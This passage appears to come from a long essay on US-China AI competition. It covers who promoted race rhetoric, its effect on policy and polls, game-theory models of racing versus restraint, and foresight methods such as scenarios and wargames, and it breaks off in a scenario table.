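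Americans have been talking about a race with China since about 2017, and on the American side this talk has been partly self-fulfilling. Liu describes how belief in a lasting first-mover advantage shaped the Biden administration's export controls. But in its five-year plan of March 2026, China promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and Liu found no concerted attempt by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. Either race talk has had little effect on China's leaders or they lack the chips to respond. It is also hard to say who started the race talk, since American fears followed China's own 2017 plan to lead the world in AI.

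### Who promoted the race, and what they wanted

Liu's article draws on a paper, written with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, about how technology companies have used the China argument in Washington. The companies' requests changed more over the years than their argument did.

| Year | Who | What they used China to argue for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding |
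| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Fewer restrictions on technology such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill on safety testing |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data |

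In 2017, Altman told officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, so the argument is little help in deciding which proposals would matter in competition with China.

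Companies on both sides of the dispute over export controls invoke the race. Amodei wants the controls tightened, but Nvidia, whose sales they restrict, calls them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology.

Some of the companies benefited from the contest. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, the data-analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, won one worth $249 million. Both had told Washington that the country had to beat its adversaries in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls talk of an arms race a "critical asset" for American firms because it brings them government patronage. This doesn't prove that the rhetoric led to the spending, since the Pentagon might well have wanted more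 AI after the release of ChatGPT anyway.

Liu writes that the people who spread the race story included researchers who feared that AGI could be catastrophic, as well as people seeking contracts. Some of these researchers worked at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global risks. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer.

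### Did the China argument change any rules?

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. The China argument may therefore have had little to do with the veto.

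Appeals to a race with China do not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the ban's supporters warned of losing the arms race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Officials sometimes point to the race to justify a decision that has already been made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, although it can hardly have been the reason for the decision.

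The executive order of 2026 is the best-documented case. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that would have let developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find and fix security weaknesses. The scheme was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. The reported objection was that voluntary review could become a licensing regime, slow American companies down and give China the lead.

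Trump gave the same reason in public, telling reporters that the order might "get in the way of that lead". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source with another explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. If the source is right, Trump might have rejected the order even if China had no AI industry, and the race was the easiest reason to defend in public.

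Fortune (2026) described the postponement as indefinite, but Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Review was still voluntary. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the main change was a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30 after companies argued that 90 would slow their releases. The lobbying therefore seems to have delayed the order by 12 days and reduced the government's time to examine each model by two-thirds, a smaller effect on policy than the headlines in May suggested.

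Abiri offers a good test for such arguments. Dropping a rule to beat China makes sense only if the lead it protects will last, the rule slows developers down, and the extra speed is worth more to national security than the safety lost. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false, which goes too far on the second. A 90-day wait is a real burden, as Frazier and Rozenshtein accept, and it looks large next to an American lead that has averaged seven months. But the wait would have applied to releases, not research, so a company could have kept training its next model while officials examined the last one. Any company that found the wait too long could also have declined to take part.

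Trump used the argument again in September, this time against a call for AI companies to slow down, a much bigger step than a review period. Amodei had made the call, and Musk and Altman had publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that the president responded the next day by saying the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that AI needed some regulation, without naming any, and thought that winning would itself help with the risks. He attributed the warnings to "negative forces" talking about "things that won't happen".

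Amodei had designed the proposal so that China would not pull ahead. Yet within days, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Trump was describing it as a conspiracy that benefited China, while Chinese state media made the opposite charge, calling it an American strategy to contain China. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies accused the executives of exaggerating or protecting their own interests.

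### Does the wording change what voters think?

Nobody can rerun May 2026 without the phone calls, but researchers can show different messages to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did this in a survey of 2,000 American adults carried out in June 2018. All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing else. The others each read one of three short news articles:

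- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

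The articles made little difference. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, reports one exception among the six comparisons (three articles, two statements). The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Average agreement was weak to begin with, so even a small shift can be a large percentage. The Hawking article carried the same warning about war and had no such effect, so the result might be due to Musk or to chance.

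In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the article in favour of staying ahead of China did not noticeably change readers' opinions. This is weak evidence that talk of a race has no effect, because even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning. Measuring the effect of the framing itself would have required a group that read about AI without any mention of a race.

Participants also saw less conflict between the two policies than most commentators do. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers on one were almost uncorrelated with their answers on the other (r = −0.05).

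A 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults found a bigger shift. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing AI weapons when asked without further context, and 53% did when asked to suppose that another country was building them. Gallup put both questions to the same people, so this was not a randomised experiment. The poll also measured responses to a supposed fact rather than to rhetoric, and a person could consistently support AI weapons only if a rival is building them. But if race talk persuades such people that a rival is doing so, the poll suggests, as a rough guide, that it could raise support by up to 14 percentage points.

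*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. The experiment varied the features of proposed AI rules, but not how rivalry was described to participants. People who saw AI as a high risk were more in favour of regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference.

Most Americans would like their country to be ahead in AI, but most would also give up some of that lead for safety, so poll results depend on whether the question makes people choose. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called American leadership in developing AI extremely or very important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. But in Change Research's *Voters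 Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The argument about falling behind China seems to have persuaded the president more than it has voters.

Talk of a race, with its warnings about falling behind, may also have convinced many Americans that China is ahead in AI, but no experiment has tested this. Americans who told Pew which country was more advanced in AI chose China by three to one, although the best American models have been ahead throughout. Zhang and Dafoe's participants already leaned the same way in 2018, when 52% rated Chinese AI research above average or better, compared with 46% for American research.

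### What rivalry pays for

Rivalry can also get useful things done. One speaker in a Brookings discussion said the United States does "very, very well" when it has a competitor, as it did with the Soviet Union. The National Security Commission on AI cited the Chinese challenge when it asked for more federal research funding as well as more weapons. In April 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) described a congressional hearing at which the chairman, John Moolenaar, called chip smuggling a pervasive threat. The same fear can lead to funding for better security at AI companies, which would protect their models from criminals as well as Chinese spies.

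Talk of a race can also help safety testing. The 2025 action plan ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and the government centre that tested DeepSeek's models also has agreements to test American models before release. A politician who cares only about beating China can therefore end up funding a centre that finds faults in American models. Sacks, the China specialist, told Liu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Supporters of safety rules can use this tactic as easily as opponents.

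People who invoke the race can also be right while having something to gain. Scale AI would profit from more military spending on AI, but the armed forces may still be too slow to adopt it. Critics of the race have interests too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups whose members' jobs AI threatens. An interest is a reason to check a claim rather than dismiss it, for example by asking how many months of delay a rule would cause and how long the lead is.

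Support for safety that is won in this way depends on the race. An official who funds testing to beat China has a reason to cut it as soon as somebody argues that testing helps China. In May 2026, one morning of phone calls was enough to stop a voluntary scheme.

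## What do mathematical models of an AI race show?

The case for racing includes a prediction about how a rival will respond. Researchers can check whether the conclusion follows from that prediction by using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The modeller decides who the players are, what they can do and how much each outcome is worth to them, then looks for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own choice. This is mainly useful for identifying which assumptions the case for racing depends on, but it cannot show that the values the modeller chose are right.

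People who think an AI race is unavoidable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In this game, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Katzke and Futerman think a different game, the stag hunt, describes superintelligence. In the stag hunt, a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect.

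### RAND's two-country model

Abraham and colleagues imagine two identical countries that choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which moves resources from reducing risk to gaining speed. Exactly one of them then builds AGI. It receives A, which represents everything a country gains by being first. The other can still adopt the technology later, so it receives a smaller amount, B. If the countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance of being first, p, is better than even. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose C, which represents the dangers of hurried development, such as loss of control, misuse of AGI to make weapons, or war between great powers.

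Suppose the country that is first receives A, the other receives B, and both lose C if either accelerates. Against a rival on the baseline strategy, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from one half to p, which raises its expected reward by (p − ½)(A − B). If that gain is larger than C, accelerating is the better choice. It is also the better choice against an accelerating rival, because the country then loses C whatever it does. So both accelerate, and each can expect the average of A and B, minus C. If neither had accelerated, each could have expected the same average without losing C, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

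If C is larger than the gain, a country does better by holding back as long as its rival also holds back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the payoffs of a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, so the countries could settle into either.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses made-up numbers and changes one of RAND's rules. Being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. Both countries lose C only if the country that builds AGI had accelerated, whereas under RAND's rule they lose it even when the careful country wins.

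If C is 2, a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of getting 8 (10 minus 2) and a 20% chance of getting 4, so its expected payoff is 7.2. The table gives one country's expected payoff in each case, under the illustration's rule and under RAND's.

| Choices | Illustration, C = 2 | Illustration, C = 3 | RAND's rule, C = 2 | RAND's rule, C = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
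| This country accelerates alone | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In the illustration, C = 2 gives a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by accelerating whether its rival is restrained (7.2 against 7) or accelerating (5 against 3.6), so both accelerate and end up with 5. C = 3 gives a stag hunt. A country does better by showing restraint if its rival does (7 against 6.4) and by accelerating if its rival accelerates (4 against 2.8).

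In general, accelerating is better than holding back against a restrained rival when C is below (p − ½)(A − B)/p, which is 2.25 here. Against an accelerating rival, it is better when C is below (p − ½)(A − B)/(1 − p), which is 9. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 2.25 and a stag hunt when C is between 2.25 and 9. Above 9, each country does best by holding back whatever the other does. At C = 10, for example, a country with an accelerating rival expects −2.8 if it holds back and −3 if it accelerates too.

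RAND's rule has only one threshold, 1.8, so the game is already a stag hunt at C = 2. Under this rule, restraint is never the better choice against an accelerating rival, however great the danger. The two rules differ on whether one country's restraint makes the world any safer. In the illustration it does, because the careful country has a 20% chance of building AGI first and sparing everyone the harm. RAND's rule is more realistic if a reckless country that loses the race builds its own AGI anyway.

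In a stag hunt, what a country should do depends on how much it trusts its rival. With C at 3 in the illustration, holding back is better only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. With C at 5, that threshold falls to 27%. Under RAND's rule, the thresholds are 60% and 36%. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier even when it does not rule out racing.

### Which game are the countries playing?

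Nobody can measure C precisely enough to tell whether it is 2 or 3 when being first is worth 10. The value of being first is just as uncertain. If C stays at 2 but being first is worth 9 instead of 10, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If being first is worth 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma even when C is 3. Two advisers who agree on all the facts about chips and laboratories could therefore recommend opposite policies if one expects a lead in AI to last for decades and the other expects it to last for months.

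Both countries' beliefs matter. Suppose American leaders think C is 3 and Chinese leaders think it is 2. China then accelerates regardless of what it expects the United States to do. American leaders who understand this accelerate too, although they would have preferred mutual restraint. The same thing happens if China's leaders agree with the Americans about the danger but the Americans don't know it. Talk of a race could therefore do harm by leading each side to think that the other cares more about winning than about the risks.

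*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that estimates of C are rising. Its evidence includes warnings from researchers, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed. Trump dismissed such warnings in September 2026, which suggests that his estimate, an important one, is still low.

Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that global AI competition is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. They liken a race to the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They argue that a race requires a prize only one side can enjoy, whereas many people can use an AI model at once, and anyone with the hardware can run DeepSeek's models. In their stag hunt, the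 "stag", or reward for cooperating, is partly commercial development that benefits both countries and partly the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as reckless use of AI in a conflict.

In RAND's terms, this means that B is close to A. If being second is worth 8 instead of 4, the illustration becomes a stag hunt once C exceeds 0.75. The argument is good for medicines and software but weaker for military power, where one side's advantage puts the other at a disadvantage. A stag hunt also requires that a country would lose by accelerating alone, which Babic and Wong do not show.

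*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses falls behind a rival that continues, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula leaves out the danger AI poses to both countries, which is the only thing that could have made restraint worthwhile.

Abraham and colleagues also consider the game of chicken and dismiss it as unrealistic, but the dismissal depends on their assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. Suppose C is 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. Under RAND's rule, a lone accelerator gets 7.8, more than the 7 it would get if both held back. Its rival gets 4.2 by holding back and only 3 by accelerating too. Each country would then want to convince the other that it will accelerate no matter what, so that the other holds back.

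All these versions assume that speed adds danger. Sarah Kreps disputes this in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If the benefits of speed outweighed its dangers, C would be negative and both countries should accelerate. Abraham and colleagues find a negative C implausible.

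### What changes when the game is repeated?

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play in rounds, because a single choice poorly describes a contest that lasts for years. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, both countries earn returns from the AI they already have, and these returns depend on their strategies.

In the simplest version, each country picks a strategy and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint can then survive even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that careful development earns more than accelerating does before AGI arrives. Under RAND's rule with C at 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.8 when AGI arrives. To offset this, careful development has to earn about 0.09 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 0.8 more if the chance is 50%. So cooperation gets harder as AGI gets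 closer. It is unclear why careful development would earn more, since companies that move faster usually have better products to sell.

Countries can also react to each other. Abraham and colleagues describe a "grim trigger", in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, and AGI again has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The cost needed to keep both countries from accelerating falls from 1.8 to 0.18, because a country that accelerates first probably gets only one round's head start before its rival responds.

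This works only if the rival notices. If noticing takes five rounds, the chance that AGI arrives in the meantime is 41%, and the cost needed rises to about 0.74. Checking compliance therefore matters at least as much as threatening retaliation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly finds, in a model of two companies, that restraint is harder to sustain when each can temporarily hide its newest capabilities. AI companies already keep some of their best models private for months.

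Repeated play does not encourage cooperation in every model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The results may differ from those of Abraham and colleagues because the countries in their model can punish each other only by speeding up, which is a milder threat than sabotage.

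### Does greater danger stop the race?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once two countries are racing to build AGI, the threat of a catastrophe will not make them both stop, however large the catastrophe would be. In the model, both countries are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. If the AGI is safe, the leader takes the prize. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer the catastrophe, even if one of them waited. Because a country would suffer the same catastrophe whether it led or followed, the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice between the two.

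Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. By Tan's formulas, a country deploys once the prize is worth more than 1.25. But if the catastrophe would cost 20, deploying is worth the risk only when the prize exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. If the catastrophe would cost 100, the upper limit rises to 26.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25.

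A country that believes it is the safer developer has even more reason to hurry. In its calculation, the value of going first rises by the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by its supposed advantage in safety. If the loss is 20 and the advantage is 10 percentage points, this adds 2, which is twice the cost of deployment. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who justify going fast in this way, though they cannot all be right that their company is the safest.

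Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. When the danger is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria. When the danger is high, restraint is still an equilibrium, but both companies racing flat out is not. The worked example has the same pattern.

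The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a pause can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader who stops limits the danger, because the danger depends on how far the leader has gone. In Tan's, waiting achieves nothing, because the rival deploys an equally risky system instead. The real situation seems to be somewhere in between. An American pause would hold back the world's most advanced models, but perhaps only for about seven months, which is how far Chinese models have trailed on average.

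Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize. If the loser received half, nobody would gain by deploying first. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more practical form of sharing, in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side loses something if it ends. The arrangement is unlikely to appeal to governments that restrict chip sales to each other.

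### Is it safer to know how far ahead the rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. All the teams have the same level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing to a rival. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

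In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams at full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2, have no chance of causing a disaster if neither knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the 33% to 19% and the 42% to 23%. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is at least 60% whatever the teams know.

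Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that Armstrong and colleagues' result about openness depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and call a race "decisive" if a small lead almost guarantees victory. In very decisive races, it is more dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In less decisive races, openness is safer, because rivals who find that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who find that they are close have less to gain by cutting corners.

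Knowing a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers examples of both. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so openness would probably have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed Americans that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead of theirs, and they hurried to catch up. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model.

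AI has features of both. Public rankings put American and Chinese AI systems close together, which is when openness about capabilities is most dangerous. But no lead so far has let anyone win outright, so the race does not look very decisive yet. Automated research could make it more so. Both mathematical models concern knowledge of how capable rivals are, so neither result is an argument against checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and in a stag hunt a country needs to know what its rival is doing.

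### Two identical countries, one winner

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries are not identical. Roussel and colleagues allow for a leader and a laggard. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, luck plays little part and the two states are equally capable, their formulas give a race when the loss from catastrophe is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when it is between about 1.6 and about 8.9.

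In another case, the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. When the cost is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". When the cost is above about 3.7, the laggard pauses too, and neither state has to trust the other. A large lead therefore makes the leader more cautious but can make an agreement harder to reach when the danger is moderate.

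There is some evidence that people behave like this laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, though they were playing a game and had no country to protect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are. In its model, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

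To treat each country as one player, Abraham and colleagues must assume that governments steer their companies, which is harder to defend. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies. Each gains from arriving early but takes account of only part of the danger its speed creates. If they race, the companies in the model take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

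Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario and used them as inputs, so the exact figures mean little. The model is more useful for showing that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its rivals slow down only partly. Each company also races harder when there are more of them. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore do little to slow AI unless both governments could bind their own companies. Governments also face contests at home. Roussel and colleagues point out that elections every four years can make short-term gains more attractive to an American administration than a long-term agreement.

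Models that assume a single winner may overstate the rewards of racing. If several developers finish close together, as teams have done in some exercises, being first is worth little more than being second. Gan considers an extreme case in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private. Having several winners could also increase the chances of disaster, since a country that comes second may still build a dangerous system.

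Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is certain to arrive. Roussel and colleagues include a variable for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. Doubt alone would not change the choice in the worked example, because a lower chance of AGI reduces expected gains and losses in the same proportion. Doubt matters once acceleration has costs that a country pays whether or not AGI arrives, such as data centres.

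When C is 2, a country gains 0.2 by accelerating against a restrained rival. If AGI has only a 40% chance of arriving, the expected gain is 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 cost of a crash programme. Against an accelerating rival, the expected gain is 0.56, so the programme is still worthwhile. Doubt about AGI therefore changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which each country does best by matching its rival.

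## Which foresight methods can widen the analysis, and how do they work?

A game theorist who leaves out an important player won't discover the omission from the mathematics, and thinking harder will only partly help. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Foresight methods help people find some of those things by having them consult others, search unfamiliar sources or ask questions in an unusual order.

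### Six methods

Horizon scanning is the simplest method. A team regularly searches sources such as patents, job advertisements, planning applications and foreign-language news for early signs of change. It ranks the signs by how much they would matter if they grew, then gives decision-makers a short list of developments to watch. This helps people who follow only what already matters. For example, an American official who tracks model rankings might miss a sudden rise in permits for power lines to Chinese data centres. Most early signs come to nothing, however, so scanning produces many false alarms.

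The Delphi method is designed to stop experts from deferring to whoever is most senior or talks most, as people do in meetings. An organiser puts a question to each expert separately, collects estimates and reasons, and sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. RAND developed the method in the 1950s. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody found out whether the later answers were closer to the truth. Experts may converge because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, so their reasons are often more useful than the final average. For example, the reasons might show that a panel disagrees because half the experts expect an AI lead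 to last for years and the other half expect spies to steal it.

Scenario planning helps planners prepare for several possible futures instead of only the one they expect. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, illustrates the procedure. In 2023 the office and more than 70 experts chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office then wrote each as an account of the year 2030. For the 2026 edition it added job losses as a sixth factor and rewrote all the scenarios.

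Planners can stress-test a policy by imagining it carried out in each of the finished scenarios and noting where it fails. The Government Office for Science also suggests adding shocks. In one of its examples, planners drop the assumption that big technology companies will quickly catch up with any rival that gets ahead, and consider what would happen instead.

In backcasting, planners start from a future they want and work back to the present. Suppose the goal is that by 2031 the United States and China can each confirm that the other is keeping an agreement on AI. Inspectors would have to be at work by 2030, so the two countries would need a successful trial by 2029, and before that they would have to agree on what the inspectors may see. Engineers would therefore need money for inspection tools in 2027. This produces a dated list of steps, divided into those a government can take alone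 and those that need cooperation from others. Backcasting is useful when officials consider only what seems possible today, but a dated plan can make an unrealistic goal seem achievable.

In causal layered analysis, which the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah introduced in the 1990s, participants question the stories behind a problem by describing it in four layers. For the AI race, the top layer is headlines, such as a report that China has narrowed the gap to 3%. The second layer is the systems that produce those headlines, including chip supply, investment and export controls. The third is a worldview, here the belief that one state must dominate, and the bottom layer is a metaphor, often the space race.

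Participants then try a different metaphor and work back up. Scott suggests the internet or the satellite navigation system GPS, which both began as military projects and became tools for the whole world. Somebody who starts from the internet will ask which countries are not yet connected instead of which country is ahead. Changing the metaphor brings out assumptions so familiar that nobody states them. A new metaphor can also mislead. For example, describing GPS as a tool for the whole world leaves out the fact that the United States still controls it.

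Exercises test assumptions about how others will behave, because the players have to respond to each other's moves. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, distinguish three sizes. A decision game takes an hour or two, and players only answer questions about a written situation. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator decides what follows from the players' moves. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare, with a separate team to judge the moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe four kinds of policy game identified by Elizabeth Bartels, a designer of national security games:

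- System exploration games bring out how experts think a problem works. The organisers might learn, for example, how Chinese and American specialists expect a lead in AI to become military power.
- Alternative conditions games put players in different circumstances and compare their decisions. One group might know how far its rival has got while another has to guess.
- Innovation games are a search for options that nobody has yet proposed.
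- Evaluation games compare what players do with a standard, such as whether they follow a government's crisis plan.

These purposes need different designs, so a game that produces a clever new treaty is poor evidence of how likely a treaty is. The Hoover Institution, which runs wargames at Stanford University, says wargames can explain how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen. A game designer writing for War on the Rocks recommends combining wargames with other methods, since a game cannot show how well a new weapon will perform or what it will cost.

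### How much does the Shell story prove?

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, pioneered the use of scenarios during the Cold War. He wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, so that officials would think through decisions they preferred to avoid. The oil company Shell later adapted the approach for business. In the early 1970s, a team under Pierre Wack described futures in which oil-exporting countries restricted supply and prices rose steeply. In October 1973, Arab producers began an embargo, and within months oil prices had roughly quadrupled. In the usual account, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat, Shell was better prepared than its competitors and came through the crisis far more successfully.

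The Shell story made scenario planning popular, but it is one case, and Wack wrote the best-known account of it. A company can do well in an oil crisis for many reasons, including where its oil fields are and what contracts it holds. Companies that wrote scenarios and did badly are also less likely to become famous examples. To credit the scenarios, one would need to know which decisions Shell made differently because of them before October 1973, and how those decisions compared with its competitors'. The story does support the more modest claim that planners can describe a disruptive event before it happens and get managers to discuss it.

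### Four worlds

This small scenario set about competition between states over AI in 2031 uses two uncertainties. The first is whether a lead in AI lasts, with rivals needing more than two years to catch up, or whether they copy it within six months. People who expect a lasting lead tend to treat AI as winner-take-all, while others see what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls a "standard" technological race. The second is whether parties to an agreement can verify that the others are keeping it. In the game models, both uncertainties affect whether a country gains by holding back.

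| World | Lead | Agreements | Who holds power | Early sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected leader | Lasts | Verifiable | The leading government, within limits that its rivals can check | The gap between the top two countries passes 14 months, and the leader lets foreign inspectors into a data centre |
| Fortress | Lasts | Not verifiable | A few officials and executives in the leading country | The gap passes 14 months, and the leading laboratories move their best work to secret sites |
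| Shared limits | Quickly copied | Verifiable | Several governments, including those of countries that make advanced chips | Rivals match each new model within six months, and inspectors in a trial find a training run that the host tried to hide |
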